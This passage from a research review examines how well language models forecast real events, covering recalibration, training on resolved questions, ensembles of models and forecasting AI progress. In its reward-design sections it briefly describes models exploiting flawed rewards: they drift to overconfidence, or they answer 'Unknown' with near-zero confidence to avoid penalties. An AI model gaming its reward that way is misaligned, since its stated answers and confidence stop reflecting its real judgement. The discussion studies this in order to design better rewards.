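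The evidence that capping helps is thin. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers from the fall 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping correlated with score at 0.48. But seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The survey also asked about many practices, some of which could correlate with score by chance, and capping may just be something that careful developers do. Capping also makes a bot's forecasts less extreme, so a lack of extreme forecasts from such a bot is not good evidence of what post-training did to the model.

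### What calibration is worth to a base model

Recalibration limits how much a base model can gain from being better calibrated. If an assistant and a base model discriminate equally well, the base model's lead can't exceed the assistant's reliability term. That term was 0.012 for the Claude Opus model Li and colleagues tested, and recalibration could remove some of it. Discrimination matters more, because recalibration can't supply it. The difference in discrimination between the best bot and the professionals in late 2024 amounted to about 0.04.

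A model that is well calibrated without recalibration is still useful where recalibration is difficult. Fitting a recalibration rule requires past forecasts from the same system on similar questions, but developers replace their models every few months, and questions about rare or distant events provide few outcomes to learn from. A base model could help in these cases if its calibration on exam questions carried over to real events, but the trials so far don't show that it does. It may also need recalibration, since a bias toward "No" in its token probabilities is the kind of error that the shift $b$ corrects.

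A fair test of a matched pair would therefore recalibrate both models on half of the questions and compare them on the rest. If the base model still scored better, its advantage would lie in discrimination, which would be a much stronger reason to forecast with it.

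## Training models on the outcomes of real events

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. Several teams have instead trained models on resolved questions, so the reward depends on what happened rather than on whether a rater liked the answer. If this produces calibrated forecasts, post-training doesn't have to damage calibration, and there is less reason to prefer base models. But all the main runs on real events started from assistants or reasoning models, so we can't tell from them whether a base model would forecast better after the same training.

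### From a news article to a reward

Training requires thousands of questions that have resolved but whose outcomes the model hasn't read about. Some teams download them from prediction markets. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, made theirs from news. One language model read about 248,000 articles and wrote up to three questions on each, with answers taken from the article. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model rejected 60 percent of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then kept the best question from each article and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. Over 40 percent of the selected questions had contained the answer outright. About 52,000 of 745,000 questions passed all the filters. Training on 30,000 unfiltered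 questions made the forecasting model worse, while training on 10,000 fully filtered ones improved it.

The model being trained gets a question, usually with some news from before the forecast date, and writes several separate lines of reasoning that each end in a probability. Suppose it gives a ceasefire chances of 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, and no ceasefire happens. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the four forecasts earn −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each:

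$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The average is −0.125, so the first three forecasts have a positive "advantage" $A_i$ and the last has a negative one. The program then raises the probability of the text that led to the first three forecasts and lowers the probability of the text that led to the forecast of 60 percent. This method is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of these teams used.

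A single outcome is a poor guide to a forecast's quality. If an event had a 30 percent chance and didn't happen, a 10 percent forecast earns more reward than a 30 percent forecast by luck. Over thousands of questions the luck averages out, and because the Brier score is strictly proper, honest probabilities earn the most. Even so, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that rewards based only on outcomes are sparse and noisy, and may encourage some models to just forecast the base rate.

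### How a proper score can produce overconfidence

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With uncertain events, this can undo the effect of a proper score. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance, and the model samples forecasts of 80 and 90 percent. If the event happens, the higher forecast earns 0.03 more than the lower one, and if it doesn't, it earns 0.17 less. On average the higher forecast is worse:

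$$0.8\times 0.03 - 0.2\times 0.17 = -0.01$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so the higher forecast gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. Because the event is four times as likely to happen as not, training favours 90 percent over the correct 80. It then favours 99 over 90 for the same reason.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this by training Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. They kept the log score as the reward and varied only the algorithm. Calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 with GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation. Two other algorithms without this division did about as well as the modified GRPO. Accuracy was 67 or 68 percent in all four cases.

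The same thing happens with real events. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with standard GRPO put 39 percent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 percent, many at exactly 0 or 100. Without the division, the share was 8 percent. But that model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, so the team added penalties for both. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the division made forecasts too extreme with either the Brier or the log score as the reward, but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

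The choice of score also affects how stable training is. The forecasting company Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, as it reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Mantic suggests that this is because the Brier score can't exceed 1. The log penalty has no upper limit, so a few badly wrong forecasts can dominate an update. The log score can still work if the program keeps forecasts away from 0 and 100 percent.

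### The main runs

Three of the main runs come from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training questions. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) reports the earliest, the study of outcome rewards reports the second, and *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the third. The table gives Brier scores before and after training, except for Mantic's run.

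| Run | Starting checkpoint | Training questions | Test questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, ranked pairs | Phi-4 14B (assistant) | 9,427 from Polymarket | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 → 0.200 |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning model) | The same | The same | 0.212 → 0.197 |
| Turtel and colleagues, outcome rewards | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning model) | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 |
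| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 5,120 generated | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| The same | The same | The same | 500 generated | 0.243 → 0.198 |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | About 10,000 generated | Metaculus bot tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Baseline score 38.6 → 45.8 |

None of these models is a base model, although *Future-as-Label* calls its starting checkpoint a "pretrained baseline".

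In the ranked-pairs study, the model made two different forecasts on each question, and preference training taught it to favour whichever was closer to the outcome, instead of rewarding each forecast with a proper score. This has the same flaw as dividing by the standard deviation, since a forecast of 90 percent beats one of 80 percent whenever the event happens, however small the gain. The models became bolder. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23 to 33 percent, and the share that missed by more than 71 points rose slightly, from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. The models' scores improved anyway, which suggests that the starting checkpoints were hedging and that simply moving their forecasts further from 50 percent might have achieved some of the same gain. In a control with randomised rankings, Phi-4's score still improved to 0.214, so about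 a third of its gain didn't come from learning from outcomes. The DeepSeek model's score didn't improve in the control.

The model trained on outcome rewards scored 0.190, slightly more accurate than OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202. It was also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.062 against o1's 0.093. It was still far less accurate than the market price, which scored 0.151. The model's score combines seven runs. A single run of a version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199.

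*Future-as-Label* tests whether repeated sampling could explain such gains. Turtel and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-32B each question seven times and took the median. This improved its score on the Metaculus questions only from 0.247 to 0.239, and slightly worsened its score on the generated questions, to 0.248. The trained model, asked once, did much better on both sets. It also beat the untrained Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger and scored 0.211 and 0.226. But the untrained Qwen3-32B was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, so it had plenty of room to improve.

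Mantic reports Metaculus's baseline score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$100\,(1+\log_2 p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic's gain from 38.6 to 45.8 is equivalent to raising $p$ from 65 to 69 percent, using a geometric average. Always forecasting 18.8 percent, the share of such questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The trained model finished marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the untrained models, and earned the largest weight in Mantic's best combination of models.

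Before training began, research agents gathered evidence on every question for Mantic's model. The model then used a tool to describe several scenarios for when the event might next happen. The tool calculated the chance that this would be before the deadline, so the model didn't have to write a probability directly. Together, the research and the tool helped more than training alone, which added only 3 points and never brought the model up to the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with both.

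Chandak and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on their 52,000 news questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The answer to most of the news questions is a name or a place, so the model gives its best answer and the probability that that answer is right. The trained model scored better than gpt-oss-120b on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration on 302 new questions from other news outlets, but gpt-oss-120b did clearly better on yes-or-no Metaculus questions. In a separate experiment, training only on open-ended news questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts at all, so a model seems to need training on the kind of question it will face.

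### Learning to search as well as to forecast

Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, another reasoning model, which searched an archive of dated news and forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before the event resolved. Training lowered its Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it can reach 2. Giving each outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

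To find the source of the improvement, the team swapped the articles that the model had found before and after training. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Four different readers improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when given the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Some of the gain was possible without training, because the untrained model scored 0.671 when it ran inside Murphy's forecasting system. On a second benchmark, though, Murphy's system provided only about a quarter of the gain that training did.

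### A failure with small models

Training on outcomes worked much worse in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025). Levy started with Qwen2.5 assistants of up to 14 billion parameters and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. After training, the models answered 50 percent to every question.

Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and used current Polymarket prices as the target instead. This worked much better, as measured by the cross-entropy between the model's forecast and the market price, where lower is better. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 1.66 to 0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. But this measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't show that the small model forecast events better.

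In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing by the standard deviation and says this weakens the results on outcome training. The division may not explain the failure, since it normally drives forecasts toward 0 and 100 percent. Noise is a plausible cause, and the successful runs suggest that larger models or more questions can overcome it. Whatever the cause, rewarding a model with a proper score doesn't guarantee a useful forecaster.

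### How much recalibration could have achieved

Recalibration might have provided much of the improvement in *Future-as-Label* with far less computation. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained model's calibration error was 0.2175. The reliability term of the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of that, about 0.047, so perfect recalibration would have lowered the model's score from 0.247 to 0.200 or better. A score of 0.200 is about 70 percent of the way to the trained model's 0.179. The same calculation for the generated questions gives about two-thirds. These figures assume a perfect recalibration rule, and chance inflates calibration error in samples this small, so a rule fitted to other questions would probably achieve less. Turtel and colleagues didn't try one. The survey of forecasting agents calls for comparing recalibration with training on outcomes, using the same model,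 data and computing budget for both.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison on biology instead of world events. Each question gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model estimates the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Platt scaling calibrated the model almost as well as training on proper scores did, but only the training improved discrimination.

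Without training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50 percent. Their probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because the team chose the benchmark's questions so that exactly half the hypotheses had support. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved their calibration somewhat. Part of what models learned in training may therefore have been this artificial base rate.

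### What written reasoning contributes

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer immediately or after written reasoning. Before training, it did better with reasoning. They then trained one version in each mode on the Brier score, and the version that reasoned did marginally worse. A third version, which output a single number instead of text and was trained on the log score, had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUC (0.820). The two versions that wrote out their probabilities were better calibrated.

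Reasoning may therefore be partly a way to work out how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, which a model can also learn from training on outcomes. Reasoning is still useful after training because it leaves an explanation that people can check, and it made the model less likely to overweight early evidence.

This finding may not extend to forecasting world events. The biology questions supply the evidence in a fixed format, whereas a tournament forecaster has to decide what to search for, notice when an article is out of date and read the resolution rules. More reasoning helped all eight of the Metaculus bots whose makers tested it, none of which had special training in forecasting. The version that answered immediately also started from the same checkpoint as the one that reasoned, so it may have benefited from earlier reasoning training. The finding does remove one objection to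 base models, their weakness at reasoning, which would matter less if a trained forecaster didn't need to reason.

### Same model, different rewards

The successful runs suggest that the training objective determines calibration, and that post-training does not in itself harm it. The best test is to train copies of one model on different rewards, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did with Qwen2.5-7B, a true base model. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other earned the same reward minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Both copies trained on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed.

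| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers evidently claimed near-certainty about everything, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 percent on HotpotQA and almost exactly that on the other tests. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The copy trained with the Brier penalty had an AUC of 0.69 and about the same accuracy. Both copies went through post-training, so the difference must come from the reward.

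The base model's poor calibration doesn't contradict the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how often sampled answers agreed rather than the confidence a model writes down. The table therefore doesn't show that training on a proper score produces better calibration than a base model's best.

When a reward combines correctness with a scoring rule, the Brier score has an advantage besides stability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the log score instead, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, reported as such, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

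Chandak and colleagues ran a similar comparison on news events. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model's combined score was worse than if it had put zero confidence in every answer. When they used Damani and colleagues' reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of only 0.01 under that scheme, so the model had little incentive to guess. Counting accuracy twice raises the average to 0.11. With that change, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time and did best overall.

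These experiments support the inference, but only if "objective" means what the training updates favour in practice, because Bereket and Leskovec got both good and terrible calibration from the same log score. Centaur's earlier success in learning to predict people's choices by imitating them also fits this.

The calibration that models learn this way partly carries over to other subjects. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on news, and it also became better calibrated on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and a broad academic test (MMLU-Pro). Igoe and colleagues trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, and found that calibration carried over but discrimination did not. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because half the hypotheses are true in every area, so a model could be well calibrated on the third area just by carrying over that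 base rate. Better calibration also doesn't make a model's probabilities fully coherent. The training on news made Qwen3-8B more consistent on most logical checks, but 46 percent worse at giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

### Starting from a base model

No team seems to have trained a base model and the assistant made from it on the same resolved forecasting questions. The closest comparison, from outside forecasting, is in *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model. It found that instruction-tuned models were slightly better starting points for further training than base models. The two did about equally well in one test, and the instruction-tuned model did better in another, apparently because its post-training had already improved its coding. The comparison did not measure calibration.

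An assistant that isn't a reasoning model can also be trained to forecast better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained about 25 percentage points in accuracy after training on Chandak and colleagues' questions, and it overtook Qwen3-235B, which had not been trained on them.

GRPO might learn more when it starts from a base model, because post-training tends to make a model's outputs less varied and GRPO learns only from differences between forecasts for the same question. If every sampled forecast for a question is 30 percent, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In the ranked-pairs study, Turtel and colleagues dropped the training questions on which repeated attempts gave the same number, which left 9,427 of 9,800. A base model's forecasts would be less usable at first, as FOReCAst showed. But that difficulty may not last long once training begins, since Damani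 and colleagues' base model learned to reason, answer and state a confidence from rewards alone.

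## Combining forecasts from several models

A base model might be useful even if it forecasts worse than an assistant. Many leading forecasting systems average several forecasts, and a weaker forecaster can improve an average if it makes different mistakes from the others.

### Why averaging helps, and when it stops

Suppose one model gives an event a 70 percent chance, another gives it 50 percent, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The average forecast, 60 percent, has a squared error of only 0.16. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule, a standard result about ensembles. For $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$ and an outcome $o$,

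$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The Brier score of the average forecast equals the members' average Brier score minus the spread of their forecasts. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, though it can score worse than the best member. Spread that is only noise does not help, because adding random errors to every forecast raises the members' average Brier score slightly more than it raises the spread.

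How much averaging can achieve depends on how similar the mistakes are. Call a forecast's mistake the difference between the forecast and the probability that the available evidence supports. If every forecaster's mistakes have variance $\sigma^2$, and those of any two forecasters have correlation $r$, the average forecast's mistakes have variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging five forecasts with equal error variance leaves 36 percent of that variance if the pairwise correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0.2, and 68 percent if it is 0.6. Adding more forecasts reduces only the independent part of the error, so at $r = 0.6$ even a thousand forecasts leave about 60 percent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit as an effective number of independent estimators, which for five forecasts is about 2.8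 at $r = 0.2$ and 1.5 at $r = 0.6$. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the forecasters share, such as a tendency to overestimate the probability of "yes".

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) shows how much correlated errors can limit the gain from combining forecasts in epidemiology. A US government ensemble of Covid-19 forecasts had errors 34 percent smaller than a simple baseline's. If the contributing models had been unbiased and their errors independent, the ensemble's errors would have been 97 percent smaller.

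Different language models' forecasting errors seem to be very highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. It concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with noise added.

This is too pessimistic, because the study measures errors against outcomes, and chance in how an event turns out affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, and two forecasters independently estimate that chance, each typically missing by 15 points. Their errors against the outcome would have a correlation of 0.90, even though their mistakes in estimating the chance are uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.75 that Li and colleagues found between Claude models has the same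 problem. Even with a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models with no shared bias would lower their Brier score by 15 percent, for example from 0.20 to 0.17, which is more than recalibration usually achieves.

### Repeated runs of one model

The simplest ensemble is one model run several times. The runs differ because the model samples its words at random and, if it can search, may find different articles. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The average forecast was 57 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the answer was no. Averaging lowered the squared error from about 0.36 for a typical run to 0.32. One run forecast 28 percent, for a squared error of 0.08, because it considered that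 the site's maps were static images, which are slow to update. The other four runs missed this, so the average reflected little of it.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a larger test, with ten runs of OpenAI's o3 on each question in one ForecastBench round. The mean of the ten runs scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run chosen at random. The median did about as well as the mean, at 0.1138. The mean's gain of 0.0042 over a single run equals the average variance of the runs, so they typically differed from their mean by 6 or 7 percentage points.

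Averaging $n$ independent runs gives $1-1/n$ of the largest possible gain, so five runs provide 80 percent of it and ten 90 percent. On a larger set of prediction-market questions, the system's score improved sharply up to five runs and only a little more by fifteen. Averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the mistakes it makes consistently, which may be why taking the median of seven runs helped Qwen3-32B so little in *Future-as-Label*.

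The team behind the system also had a language model read the ten runs and produce a single forecast:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, no combining | 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the runs and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A "supervisor" model looks into disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two ways of using a reader did worse than the plain mean, and the team found that models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor lists where the runs differ, searches for evidence on those points, and replaces the mean only when its confidence in the revision is high.

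The evidence that the supervisor helps is weak. Its lead over the plain mean is 0.0015, which is smaller than the 0.0017 difference between the technical report's two figures for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199. The full system's final score, 0.1076, also equals the score reported for the plain mean after the same statistical correction. Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary experiments and found it did worse than the mean.

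### Forecasts from different models

Different models can disagree because their developers used different data and training methods, not just by chance. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, ran an early test with 12 models. They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament three times and took the median of all the forecasts, which scored 0.20. The median of the human crowd, drawn from 925 forecasters, scored 0.19.

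The result became known as evidence that a crowd of models can rival a crowd of people, but the test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is a very large gap. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, though with 31 questions that could be luck. The 12 models' scores averaged 0.23, so the combined forecast beat the average model but not the best one. The models also shared a bias toward yes, which taking the median can't correct. Their forecasts averaged 57 percent, but only 45 percent of the questions resolved yes.

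In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 could revise their forecasts after seeing the human crowd's median. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did significantly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. This is further evidence that models are not very good at combining forecasts themselves.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) compared groups of three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with groups of three copies of one of them, on 202 Metaculus questions. When all members of a group had the same information, the median forecast of the mixed groups had a log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) of 0.501, against 0.525 for the groups of copies. Each model then received its group's forecasts and reasoning and revised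 its own forecast. The mixed groups improved to 0.481, while the groups of copies worsened to 0.545. Only the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not be after correcting for the study's four comparisons.

Aitchison and three colleagues at Mantic asked which five forecasts to average if a system can afford only five. Their candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and the version of gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained on real outcomes. They scored all 101 mixes with at most three forecasts from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best mix without it:

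| Model removed | Forecasts in best mix | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that removing either from the combination barely lowered its Metaculus baseline score. Mixing those two beat the better one by at most about 0.6 points, whereas adding the fine-tuned model raised the score by about 2.7 points.

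These differences are small. A gain of 1.7 points means assigning about 1 percent more probability to what happened. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. Their main finding is that, among equally accurate models, the one that disagrees most with the rest adds the most. This is still plausible because it follows from the identity at the start of this section.

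*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) seems to offer stronger support for diversity. Fifteen models without search gave probabilities on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The plain mean of their forecasts scored 0.313, while a logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions scored 0.241. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), but a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

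However, diversity doesn't help much when the models have very little information about the questions. The plain mean scored 0.313, much worse than always answering 50 percent, and ranked the questions no better than chance. The regression barely beat the base rate, which would have scored 0.249, and much of its improvement probably came from moving overconfident forecasts toward the middle. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts, and could only give probabilities between 27 and 73 percent, did almost as well as the regression, at 0.243. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 could also be chance.

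### Pushing the average outward

An average of several forecasts is often too cautious, even when none of the individual forecasts is. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 67 percent, so the average is also 67 percent. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at four to one, or 80 percent.

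The usual correction is to average the forecasts' log-odds and multiply by a factor $d$:

$$\text{logit}(\hat p)=\frac{d}{n}\sum_i \text{logit}(p_i)$$

With $d = 2$, the two forecasts of 67 percent become 80 percent. But if both forecasters had read the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 67 percent, and 80 percent would be overconfident. The right $d$ therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Ten runs of one model that find the same articles should need a smaller $d$ than ten people with different sources.

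Averages are also too cautious because forecasts near 0 and 100 percent have more room to err toward 50 percent than away from it. If the evidence supports 95 percent, a forecast can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Forecasts of 99, 95 and 70 percent average 88 percent. Averaging their log-odds, with $d = 1$, gives 94 percent.

In *AIA Forecaster*, using Platt scaling to move the plain mean away from 50% improved the score about four times as much as the supervisor appeared to. Averaging the log-odds and applying the same factor, $\sqrt 3$, was slightly worse, scoring 0.1085 compared with 0.1076. Murphy got a small improvement from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. In Douven's test, the same change worsened the Brier score of the average forecast, from 0.312 to 0.360 for the ten cloud-hosted models and from 0.340 to 0.378 for the five smaller, locally run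 models. This is expected when the forecasts are already overconfident.

The average of well-calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated. Both forecasters in the example are perfectly calibrated, so events to which either gives 67 percent happen 67 percent of the time. But when both give 67 percent, the event happens 80 percent of the time, so their average is too low. An ensemble may need recalibration even if all its members are well calibrated, which makes a base model's calibration less valuable there. The base model would mainly have to contribute information that the other models lack.

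### Would a base model improve the mix?

How accurate a base model has to be depends on how much it disagrees with the assistant. Let $A$ be the assistant's Brier score, $B$ the base model's, and $S$ the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the base model gets weight $w$, the combined forecast scores

$$(1-w)A+wB-w(1-w)S$$

Some weight on the base model helps whenever $B-A$ is less than $S$, and the best weight is

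$$w=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{B-A}{S}\right)$$

Suppose the assistant scores 0.18, the base model scores 0.20, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so $S = 0.04$. The base model should get a quarter of the weight, and the mix scores 0.1775. If the base model scored 0.22 or worse, it should get none. A model whose forecasts were the assistant's plus random noise would also get none, because the noise would raise $B-A$ and $S$ equally.

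A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. On 1,610 forecasts for prediction-market questions, *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A regression gave the AI system a third of the weight, and the mix scored 0.106, better than either alone. On an easier set of 76 questions, the AI system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and a mix of the two scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI system alone.

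Combining forecasts from the OLMo base models in FOReCAst with an assistant's would probably not improve on the assistant alone. If OLMo-2-7B's score of 0.44 is an ordinary Brier score, its forecasts would have to differ from those of an assistant scoring 0.18 by more than 50 percentage points on a typical question to help. A much larger base model, with a suitable prompt and the same news articles as the assistant, might be accurate enough to help.

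A base model might make different mistakes from assistants because it hasn't had their additional training. Developers train assistants in similar ways, which could give them similar biases, such as the lean toward textbook answers that Shapira and colleagues found in predictions of human behaviour. Mantic's results also show that a model with an unusual final stage of training can forecast differently from the leading assistants while being just as accurate.

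A base model and an assistant made from it learned from the same pretraining text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, were more likely to make the same errors. An assistant's forecasts may therefore improve more when combined with those of another developer's base model than with those of its own. The same study found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, so a base model accurate enough to be useful might also share more of the assistant's errors.

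The variety of a base model's samples is a weaker argument for using one. For one-word answers, averaging a very large number of samples gives the model's probability of "Yes", which a researcher can read off directly. For longer outputs, such as news reports set after the deadline, averaging removes random differences between the reports, but the result is only as good as the model's average forecast. A researcher needs more samples when they vary more, and the added variety improves the final forecast only if it brings in considerations that a less varied model would miss.

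We found no test that added a true base model to an ensemble of assistants and scored the ensemble on real events. Such a test would need to recalibrate the ensemble both with and without the base model. Otherwise, a base model whose forecasts stayed near the base rate could appear to add information when it was only making the overconfident assistants' combined forecast less extreme. The test would also need to compare adding the base model with adding another assistant, since almost any reasonable extra forecast might improve the average.

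The label "base model" is misleading here too. An appendix to *AIA Forecaster* compares "different base models", but they include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are all post-trained. The closest to a real example may be Falcon-180B, one of the 12 models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. Its developer released a base and a chat version, and the paper doesn't specify which one they used. Falcon-180B scored 0.21, the same as Claude 2, and had the smallest reliability term of the 12 models, at 0.027 compared with 0.075 for GPT-4. This would be mildly encouraging for base models if they tested the base version, but they more likely tested the chat version, because they used web interfaces and a prompt full of instructions.

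## Using language models to forecast AI progress

People who fund AI safety work or shape AI policy want forecasts of AI progress, and language models could supply them cheaply. Alexander expects such forecasts to influence decisions quickly, because many people in AI safety already take forecasting seriously. But AI progress is hard for language models to forecast, because many of the questions take years to resolve, the trends are steep, and the models learned about AI from text that describes weaker systems than those that exist when someone asks the question.

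### Why AI progress is a hard case

Forecasters improve by making predictions and checking them, which they can hardly do for questions about the distant future. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that short-range practice may teach the wrong habits. For example, the rule "Things will change more slowly than you think" works well for predictions about next month but may mislead forecasters about the next decade. A language model trained or recalibrated on questions that resolve within weeks could learn the same rule.

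Long-range forecasting tournaments take years to score. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts on 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of these had known outcomes when the organisers first checked accuracy, and the next group resolves in 2030. Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A language model's good record on short-term questions may be an equally poor guide to its forecasts for 2040.

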